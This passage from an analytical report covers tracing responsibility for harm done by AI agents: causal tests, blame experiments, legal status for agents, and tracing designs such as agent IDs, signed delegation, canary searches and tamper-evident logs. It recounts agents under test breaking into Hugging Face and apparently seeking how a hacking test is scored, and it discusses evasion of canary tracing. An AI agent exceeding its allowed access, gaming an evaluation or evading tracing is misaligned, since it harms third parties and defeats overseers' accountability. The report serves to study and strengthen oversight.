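All of this assumes that investigators can identify whose act caused the harm. They may not be able to do so with the but-for test when several agents could each have caused it.

Suppose agent A opens a circuit breaker and blacks out a city, while agents B and C stand ready to send the same command if A fails. Without A, the blackout would still have happened because B would have sent the command. A is therefore not a but-for cause, even though A's command opened the breaker and the others did nothing, and attribution laundering exploits this weakness in the but-for test.

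The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual cause that deals with such backups by letting the investigator hold some facts fixed while changing others. B and C sent no command, so the investigator holds their inaction fixed and then removes A. The breaker now stays closed, so A is an actual cause of the blackout, and B and C are not because they did not act.

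Sardianos and colleagues propose to run this test by replaying the recorded events many times, with A suppressed and the chosen facts held in place. They would count A as a cause if the replays showed, with 95 percent confidence, that suppressing it lowered the chance of harm by more than a stated threshold. Investigators can try only so many combinations of fixed facts, so failing to find a cause does not exonerate anyone.

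Simultaneous acts are a harder case. If A and B both send the command, and either command would have been enough, the version of the test that Sardianos and colleagues use still does not count A's command alone as a cause, because the investigator can hold B only to what B actually did, which was to send the command. Under this version, the two commands together are the cause. An earlier version also lets the investigator suppose that B stayed silent, so each command counts as a separate cause.

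Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers may find easier to use, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A's command and a working breaker are together sufficient for the blackout, but the breaker alone is not. The same is true of B's command, so both commands are causes. Kiener reaches a similar result about responsibility. If two assassins shoot the same victim at once and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death.

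Formal accounts differ on this. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's measure gives a cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Two simultaneous commands, either of which would have caused the harm alone, would get one half each, and a hundred would get one hundredth each. An operator could then reduce each agent's share by launching more agents.

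But an operator who launched all hundred agents can't use this arithmetic to avoid responsibility. The agents would have issued no commands without the launch, so the launch is an ordinary but-for cause. Laundering responsibility is more useful when the agents belong to different people, each of whom can say that their own agent made no difference, or when nobody knows who launched them.

### A measure of attribution laundering

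Sardianos and colleagues also propose a number, the synergy residual, to show when harm came from a combination of agents. It compares the harm averted by removing all the agents with the total averted by removing each one alone:

ρ = [v(all) − (v(1) + v(2) + v(3))] / v(all)

Here v is how much the probability of the harm falls when an investigator removes the agents in question and lets the others continue, which may include stepping in. The formula is for three agents.

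Suppose first that the three agents are interchangeable and any one of them can cause the blackout. Removing all three prevents it, so v(all) is 1. Removing only one does not, because either of the other two can still cause it, so each separate value is 0. The result is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

Now suppose the agents act in sequence. One steals a password, another uses it to enter the network, and the third opens the breaker. Removing any one agent prevents the blackout, so each separate value is 1. The result is (1 − 3)/1 = −2.

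A common way to divide up an effect, the Shapley value, would give every agent one third in both cases and hide the difference between them. But the synergy residual also gives the same answer for some very different events:

| What the three agents did | Averted by removing all | Averted by removing each alone | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acted, and any one was enough | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| One acted, and two stood ready to replace it | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
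| Each was a necessary link in a chain | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 |
| One acted alone, and two were bystanders | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One was necessary, along with either of the others | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

A value of 1 therefore does not show which agents acted, and an agent may have had accomplices even if the value is 0. The number also does not show that anyone spread the act out on purpose, because engineers routinely run spare copies of a program so that a service survives a fault. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that this looks just like laundering. They also warn against reading 1 − ρ as the share of harm due to individuals.

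The proposed measure has not been calibrated on incidents with known causes. It depends on replaying events faithfully, which may be impossible if the company hosting the model has since changed it. It concerns agents, so it cannot identify the person who launched them or show what that person intended.

### How people assign cause and blame

Judges and jurors often rely on common sense about causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on such judgments, with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. In most of the stories, an AI hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They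 also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself, with these average ratings:

| What the user did | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Mentioned his political plans, and the AI chose both goal and method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

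Participants blamed the user most when he had ordered the crime, although the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the method, they blamed it more than him. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. In that last story the user had only told the AI about his plans, but his average blame rating was still 49.

Another experiment reversed the roles. When an AI told a human to hack the bank and the human did, participants rated the human's blame at about 87 and the AI's at about 57. The human's rating was almost the same as that of a human who had ordered an AI to hack the bank. When the AI asked only for money and the human decided to hack, the human's ratings for cause and blame rose above 90.

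Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the stories. In one, the developer had released the AI despite tests showing that it could suggest attacks on banks. In another, the developer had not tested the AI properly. When the user had ordered the hack, participants rated the developer's causal role at 78 on average, compared with 86 for the user and 54 for the AI. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially when he had asked only for money, but had little effect on the AI's.

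The final experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated him 25 as a cause, compared with 51 in the earlier experiment. A defence lawyer might exploit this by describing one agent as a collection of parts. The two experiments recruited separate groups, whose average ages differed by about eight years, so the effect needs a direct test.

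Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible. But the gap argument is about whom it is fair to blame, and opinion ratings cannot settle that. If anything, the results support Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to hold responsible. The developer had also behaved badly in both stories, so the experiments did not test how people would judge a careful one. And participants were told who had decided what, whereas real investigations often have to find that out.

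### Legal duties for agents

If no person is at fault, the law could make the agent itself answerable. Porter and colleagues note that most legal scholars oppose making AI systems legal persons, but proposals for some legal status range from duties alone to rights such as owning property.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties without full personhood. It warns about AI henchmen, agents so obedient that they will break the law for whoever directs them. An employee can refuse to commit a crime, perhaps from fear of prison, but an agent trained only to do what its user wants has no such reason to refuse. The paper argues that developers should design agents to obey important laws even when instructed otherwise. This would give the law a standard for judging an agent's conduct without giving the agent rights. The main benefit is that the agent would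 refuse before any harm occurs. The proposal offers less protection against someone who trains the refusals out of an open-weight model.

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that future AI systems that are highly capable and have goals that conflict with people's should have rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. If people can switch such a system off or seize what it has at any time, it may have reason to attack first, and people who expect that have reason to act first too. The rights would give the system something to gain from continued cooperation, and therefore something to lose, so a fine could matter to it.

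Whether a penalty could deter an AI agent is a separate question from whether the agent can suffer. A penalty deters an agent only if the agent expects it, is able to act differently, and chooses so as to avoid it. Today's agents meet these conditions poorly. A run may end long before a court hears the case, and the next run may have no record of the last. An agent that owns no property loses nothing when it is fined, and deleting one copy of an open-weight model leaves the other copies intact.

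The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives another reason for penalties, which is that human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors. Criticism makes people revise how they see a situation in which they chose wrongly, and future robots might have a machine guilt that does the same. For a present-day agent, the nearest equivalent is retraining by the developer. Retraining may well prevent the agent from repeating the harm, but it doesn't require a court and would do little to satisfy a family that wants someone punished. An agent that did respond to penalties might also learn to hide its part in the harm.

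The main objection to giving agents legal status is that it would shield operators from liability. If the maintenance firm could register its agent as a separate legal person with no money, the families would win their case over the power failure but collect nothing, because the defendant would be the agent and not the firm. Companies already limit their losses by placing risky work in subsidiaries with few assets. Danaher also worries that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame so that they can avoid it themselves.

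The objection is strongest against giving agents property and a separate legal identity. It is weaker against O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, because an agent's duties can exist alongside those of the people who built and deployed it. A legislature could also require insurance for any agent with legal status and keep its operator liable. Without such safeguards, a law that made the agent a separate defendant could restore much of the defence that California's AB 316 took away from companies.

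## The view that agents must be made traceable before they act

Some computer scientists treat attribution as mainly an engineering problem, because no rule about responsibility helps if nobody can find the operator. Investigators cannot recover evidence that nobody kept, so these scientists want companies to build ways of tracing an agent to an account or a named person before anything goes wrong.

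### Evidence split between victim and host

Chocron and colleagues argue that attribution fails because the victim sees what the agent did and the host sees the account, but neither can connect the two. The victim's evidence does not show which company hosted the model, and the host cannot quickly use an outside complaint to identify one session among the many running at the time. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, attribution had to wait until the victim's investigation was linked to a separate one at OpenAI.

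Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, and they do not think agents are inherently more anonymous than human attackers. They worry that agents could cause incidents faster than people can investigate them, since each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. That argument is weaker for a disaster that kills 60 people, because a government would assign as many investigators as it needed. The investigators would still have to work quickly, because the agent might still be running and the host might soon delete its logs.

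### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running agent an ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance history. An agent's ID would likewise identify a single run, roughly one chat session, because two runs of the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them.

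Existing identifiers are too coarse to trace an action to a particular agent. The access token an agent uses on a hotel-booking site identifies an account or device, and only on that site. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that internet addresses may not reliably identify a particular agent either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that all agents built from the same model release have the same weight fingerprint, so investigators could not use it to tell them apart.

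An ID in this proposal consists of a unique identifier and a set of attributes. Chan and colleagues suggest that the attributes include a document describing the system, a link to past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent connects to critical infrastructure. Others can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from the company it names and belongs to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues think that existing encryption, digital signatures and content-labelling standards could meet these conditions.

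Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who starts an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different hosts, and each gives its ID to a telephone company, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the hosts, get a warrant for the logs if they need one, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably reach the same user through internet providers, and that IDs might only save time.

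Backers of this proposal recommend only limited experiments. They think services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps limiting what those agents can do.

### Signed delegation from a named person

An ID shows which agent acted, but not who authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the login systems that people already use to show this. Under the OAuth 2.0 standard, when a calendar app needs to read someone's airline bookings, the person logs in and approves, and the app receives a token that lets it fetch the bookings later. A second standard, OpenID Connect, adds a token with information about the person.

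These standards fit agents badly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from that person to one app. Without changes, operators tend either to let the agent pose as the user or to give it a permanent key with very broad access. Either way, no one can tell from the service's records whether the person or the agent acted.

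South and colleagues would use three tokens:

- A user token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

The user logs in with an identity provider such as Google, then registers the agent there and signs the delegation. When the agent contacts a service, the service checks the tokens before letting it act. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires the service to check each step when one agent passes work to another, and forbids an agent from passing on more permission than it has.

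Suppose an engineer at the maintenance firm in the power failure had signed a delegation allowing an agent to read sensor data for eight hours. If the grid's control system enforced that limit, it would have refused a command to open a breaker and recorded the engineer's name in its log. South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce such limits because a language model can misread its instructions or follow someone else's. The engineer could still write the limits in plain English and have a model translate them into formal rules, but a person should check the translation. People asked to check too many translations may approve them without reading them.

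A signed delegation would also make it harder for a company to disown its agent. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given a customer, and lost. But the signature proves only that someone authorised the agent to act within certain limits, not that they wanted what the agent then did. An intruder also has no reason to present a delegation.

The design builds on protocols that people use every day, but South and colleagues report no experiments with it. Sardianos and colleagues note that no identity standard in production traces an agent's authority back to the person who originally granted it.

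### Planting a signal and searching the host's logs

Chocron and colleagues' protocol needs no cooperation from the agent or its operator. It uses a canary, a distinctive signal planted in something the agent will read. The signal passes into the model's input and then into the host's logs, where it marks the account.

Besides the operator, the agent, the host and the victim, the protocol involves a fifth party, an authority such as the police or a platform's own abuse team. The victim reports the harm to the authority, which then carries out the protocol with the host:

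1. The authority plants the canary where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can contact it directly. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next, such as the next computer on a network that the agent is searching.
2. It notes when the agent read the canary, and asks each participating host to search a short period around that time.
3. The host searches every session that was active in that period.
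4. The host makes a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or return the results to the authority for further investigation.

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as an invented reference code in a support message. In tests where the operator was not trying to avoid detection, the search found every code the researchers had put into conversations and every random identifier they had put into test servers' responses. But ordinary processing can remove a string before it reaches the model. When a language model first extracted a web page's content, the best-placed visible strings still got through more than 60 percent of the time.

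A more robust canary relies on meaning. The authority secretly picks several properties from a long list, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech, and works them into what the agent hears or reads. Many callers are angry, but far fewer are angry, keep mentioning gardening and answer every question with a question within the same few minutes. The host uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties, and counts a session as a match if the classifier detects enough of the chosen ones.

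Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, on real web pages from a public archive, and on an agent solving hacking exercises. The table shows some of their results when nobody was trying to defeat the search. The last column shows how many false matches to expect among 10,000 unrelated sessions at each false-match rate.

| Material | Properties planted | Needed for a match | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched | False matches per 10,000 |
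|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Hacking exercises | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

A large host may have far more than 10,000 sessions active at once, so a single match is poor evidence against anyone. Repeating the search would help if the agent kept running. If the errors were independent, two searches with the first setting in the table would wrongly match about 2 sessions in 10,000 and find the right one about 93 percent of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a long or unusual session could match twice for the same reason.

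The tests have other weaknesses. Chocron and colleagues did not use a host's real logs. They estimated the false-match rate for hacking from only 150 sessions, so one extra match would change it by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked examples of web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

Detection fell when the simulated operator resisted tracing. In the worst case reported for five planted properties, the search found only 19 percent of marked conversations. But resistance can also make the agent less effective. In a separate set of hacking exercises, it cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent.

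The protocol works best on an agent that is still active, because nobody can plant a canary for an agent that cut the power last week and then stopped. But Chocron and colleagues also allow any sufficiently long text to serve as a marker if the agent read it and no other session in the period contains it. The power company might therefore be able to use an unusual error message that its own equipment sent to the agent, if the host had kept the logs.

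### Recording outside the agents' reach

Host logs cover only calls to the model. HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, would record much more of what a group of agents does. It assumes that those who produce the record may be responsible for the harm. Agents may write misleading explanations, and whoever controls the logging system may delete or invent entries.

The design therefore puts separate recorders, which are ordinary programs and not agents, at five points:

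- when an agent calls a model
- when it uses a tool
- when it sends a message to another agent
- when it writes to stored memory
- when it delegates a task

The agents cannot give the recorders instructions or reach the keys that sign the entries. Each recorder numbers its entries in order, so an investigator who finds entries 41, 42 and 44 knows that entry 43 is missing. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. The recorders continuously publish summary hashes in a log that nobody can rewrite. This lets a company keep its records private and later prove that the ones it hands over are the originals.

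The numbering can also trigger an alarm while the agents are still running, and the system could hold a risky action until a person approves it. Before the agents start, the organisation deploying them has to sign and publish a list of what it will and will not record. A court could then tell whether evidence had gone missing or had never existed. The guarantee covers only the channels on that list.

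Sardianos and colleagues also limit what investigators may conclude from a record, using four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest finding allowed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the transcript | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder, checked for changes and gaps | A description of what was recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus replays showing that the harm depended on an act | A claim about what caused the harm |
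| E3 | E2, plus independent records from separate organisations | A claim naming the person or organisation behind the agent |

An organisation that makes no sealed record cannot get beyond E0, however good the later investigation. To reach E3, it needs to have made arrangements with other organisations before the incident.

In the power failure, the maintenance firm's sealed records could be enough to show that its agent sent a command to a breaker. Showing that the command caused the blackout would require replays, and naming the firm would also require matching records from another party, such as the host or the power company. These limits would discourage investigators from accusing someone on the strength of a single log, but they are too strict for an investigation as a whole. Police might identify the militant group through payments, seized phones or an informant without replaying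 anything. And where a changed model makes replays unreliable, Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators should not claim E2. Under the tiers, that would rule out E3 too, so in many cases involving commercial models investigators could never name who was responsible.

Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system". They have not shown that a busy company could afford to record all five points, or measured how much the recording would slow its agents.

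### What the law requires companies to log and report

No law covered here requires every agent to carry an ID or keep a sealed record. The main duties are narrower, and some do not apply yet.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they establish that their system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can file an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

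Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. It probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because an amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rule that decides which systems count as high-risk. The amendment did not postpone Article 73 itself. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

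The Act's logging rules have been postponed. Once they apply, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short, since intruders can stay hidden in a network for a long time and lawsuits take even longer. Their design would let companies delete the contents of old logs but keep the hashes for years. A hash can show that a surviving copy is genuine but cannot restore a deleted record.

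According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk uses include safety components in critical infrastructure, so an agent that helps keep the grid safe might count. A general coding agent probably would not become high-risk for its provider just because a militant group used it against a power station. In September 2025, after the Act's August deadline, the Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under Article 73 and invited comments on how the article fits with other reporting duties (European Commission, 2025, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

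California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The power failure could meet that description. The law does not require developers to log what agents do.

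Under both laws, the reporting deadline depends on when the company learns of the incident. A developer that does not know its model was involved has nothing to report, so the reporting duties do not solve the problem of split evidence. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) recommends mandatory logging of agents' decisions. It cites British law on self-driving vehicles, which requires manufacturers to share operating data so that insurers and courts can work out who was at fault.

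### Open-weight models and uncooperative hosts

The canary protocol does not cover agents that run on an operator's own machines, since no host keeps logs of them. Chocron and colleagues reply that malicious operators often choose hosted models anyway, because these are easy to use and the most capable. They cite the espionage group that used Claude Code. The protocol would also cover an open-weight model that a commercial service runs for its customers. But an attacker needs only a model good enough for the job, so their argument gets weaker as open-weight models improve.

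IDs and delegation can work without a host. South and colleagues say that organisations running their own models can issue the tokens, and Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service that would give IDs to agents people run at home. This helps honest operators, who could otherwise lose access to services that require an ID. EU law does little to make other operators' agents traceable. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on banned practices or transparency.

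A host may also refuse to help. The canary protocol depends on the host to search honestly and keep the request secret from the operator, and a host in another country may have no duty to do either. HANSARD handles dishonest recording somewhat better, because one organisation's false log may conflict with another's true one, though an investigator still has to work out which is false.

Regulators can put pressure on hosts under their jurisdiction. The 2026 amendment allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to retain data, and to impose daily penalties on companies that do not submit to an investigation. But the Office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so these powers cannot replace a criminal investigation.

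### Privacy and lawful users

Most sessions in a canary search belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the host so that the authority does not see unrelated conversations, and they want hosts to limit, record and review requests. An innocent customer could still have their account suspended or be visited by the police because of a false match. A government could also use the method to find out who runs an agent that gathers evidence of official corruption. These risks depend largely on who may make a request and whether a court has to approve it.

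IDs raise a broader concern because agents would present them all the time, even when no one suspects harm. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal its user, and that governments could force companies to disclose who is behind an ID. They also worry about false accusations if someone misuses another person's ID, and say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

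Signed delegation could let the identity provider see every service that a person's agents visit. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. A power company could then learn that an agent works for an approved contractor without learning which engineer signed for it, and investigators could get the engineer's name from the contractor after an accident.

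The loss of privacy also depends on how many agents need an ID. Chan and colleagues would focus any ID requirement on services that directly affect the world, such as large payments and contact with people. By the same reasoning, a power company could demand an ID and a signed delegation from every agent that can operate a breaker, while agents used to plan holidays would need neither.

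## Can an attack be traced to the people who deployed the agent?

Attackers have no reason to register their agents or sign for what the agents do. Investigators therefore have to work backwards from the traces an attack leaves, as they already do with human hackers. If these methods also work on agents, there is less need to build tracing systems in advance. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well they work, although in all three the model's developer had records of what the agent did.

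### How investigators trace human hackers

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. On the technical level, investigators use log files and malicious programs to establish how an intruder got in and what they did. On the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other intelligence and the political context to develop competing explanations. On the strategic level, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why, and look for weak points in the analysis. Uncertainty usually grows from the technical level to the strategic one, because logs can show which commands ran but rarely why someone ran them.

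Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution comes in degrees, and that its quality depends partly on how many kinds of sources investigators can use. For example, Moonlight Maze was a set of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. American investigators began with digital evidence, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies rarely have such sources, so Rid and Buchanan think that states with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution.

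One person's carelessness is sometimes enough to trace an attack. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike followed the online name "cpyy" through registration records to someone named Chen Ping and then to Chen's online photo album. Details in a folder of office pictures, including military hats and buildings, led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

Other clues, such as working hours and language, are weaker. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake both. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a pattern that matched business hours in Shanghai. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto. Reused code is better evidence if few people have access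 to it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important parts that were not widely available.

The effort that goes into an investigation depends largely on the damage. A company may ignore a break-in that seems to have done no harm.

### A false flag that investigators saw through

On 9 February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, South Korea. Within days, research teams found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

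The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools add a little-known record, called a Rich header, to each program they produce, listing the tools used to build it. The file-erasing part of Olympic Destroyer had exactly the same Rich header as an earlier Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same set-up.

Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* describes how Kaspersky's analysts compared the header with the code. The header belonged to a program made with Microsoft's Visual Studio 6, from 1998, but the code contained parts that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The analysts later found another copy of the file-erasing program with a genuine header, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels in PyeongChang. The attackers had probably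 been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that what the analysts found on an affected server in a South Korean hotel did not fit Lazarus, and neither did the motive. These inconsistencies led them to go back and check the header by hand. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, doubts at the operational level led the analysts to correct a mistake at the technical level.

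Exposing the forgery removed a reason to blame North Korea but did not identify the attacker. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. Russia had a motive, since its athletes could not compete under their own flag at those Games. In its announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice thanked authorities in at least five countries, as well as Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, for their help. Prosecutors would still have to prove the charges at a trial.

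A capable AI agent could make a more consistent forgery than this one, but it would have more trouble giving North Korea a plausible motive or changing records that other organisations hold.

### Which clues an agent removes

Many of the traditional clues exist because a person was typing. An agent removes some of them and leaves others:

| Clue | What it suggests about human hackers | When an agent does the work |
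|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Time zone and national holidays | Disappear if the agent runs unattended, but remain if people approve its steps |
| Language | Native language and computer settings | Mostly disappears from text and code that the model writes |
| Coding habits | Links between attacks by the same group | Become weaker, because many operators use the same models and public tools |
| Skill | Whether an amateur could have done it | Becomes weaker, because the model supplies much of the skill |
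| Servers, accounts and payments | Who rented or paid for them | Remain, but may lead to strangers whose accounts the agent took over |
| Choice of target | Motive | Remains if a person chose the target |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how little working hours can reveal, since nobody could work out a time zone or a weekend from the timing of the intruder's actions. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of these actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a count of 7,677 for Saturday, 11 July, and only 1,135 for the Friday before.

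Investigators have long used the skill an attack required to shorten the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some real ones for testing, which ruled out almost everyone except a few governments. An agent can replace some of the experts but can't supply the centrifuges. Investigators can therefore still rule out suspects who had no access to the rare equipment or secret plans an attack required, but when it required only competent hacking, they can rule out fewer people than they used to.

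Agents also create new evidence. They may act faster than any person could, which at least shows that software was doing the work. They often keep notes. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the agent wrote files listing stolen passwords, the services it had discovered and its progress, so that one human operator could take over from another. If police seized a computer containing such files, they would have a detailed record of the attack.

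### How two investigations met in the Hugging Face case

Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems in the week of 13 July 2026. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described the attacker as an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement.

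By then Hugging Face had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had tried commercial models first, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company still did not know which model had attacked it, or whether that model ran on a commercial host or on the attacker's own computers.

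On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

Two days later, an internal monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which staff linked to a test of its models' hacking abilities. Nothing at the time connected this with Hugging Face. The agents had also been causing trouble inside OpenAI's own network, which set off the alert. OpenAI later concluded that this behaviour was not part of the chain of events that led to the break-in.

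OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account that the agents had been using for storage at another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its intruder. It also said its own investigation had found the same storage account and a hostname (a computer's network name) belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

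*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate because the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI had records of the agents' activity throughout that week. It has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

No single match proved the connection. An intruder who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted its hostname, much as the makers of Olympic Destroyer planted a North Korean header. Credentials can circulate among several thieves, and OpenAI wrote that the shared credentials showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. But an outsider would have found it very hard to plant all three matches in both companies' records. OpenAI also had a strong interest in denying the attack, so its admission is much better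 evidence than a militant group's boast.

The storage account belonged to an unrelated user whose credentials had already leaked onto the internet. The agents also used another stranger's computing environment as a base. An investigator who traced the attack to either account holder and stopped there would have accused someone uninvolved, even though the storage account later helped to connect the two inquiries.

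In late July Hugging Face released a detailed timeline, which the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. While fighting the intrusion, the company had recovered some of the agent's logs from the outside base. It matched these against its own platform's logs and, without needing OpenAI's, reconstructed the roughly 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, that the agent took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Most of this work concerned what had happened, and a longer list of actions would not by itself have shown who the operator was.

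The targets were a better clue to who was behind the attack. The agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed connected with tests of AI hacking ability. Hugging Face inferred that the goal was to steal the solutions, while METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Either motive suggests that the attack came from someone testing an AI, since an ordinary criminal would have little use for such files.

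Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face might still have found equivalent evidence, including a company's hostname, but it would have needed the company to compare records and admit its part. A company that feared sanctions, or had orders from its government to keep quiet, might have refused. The hostname would then have been a serious lead, but the company could have claimed that someone had planted it.

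### The espionage campaign of 2025

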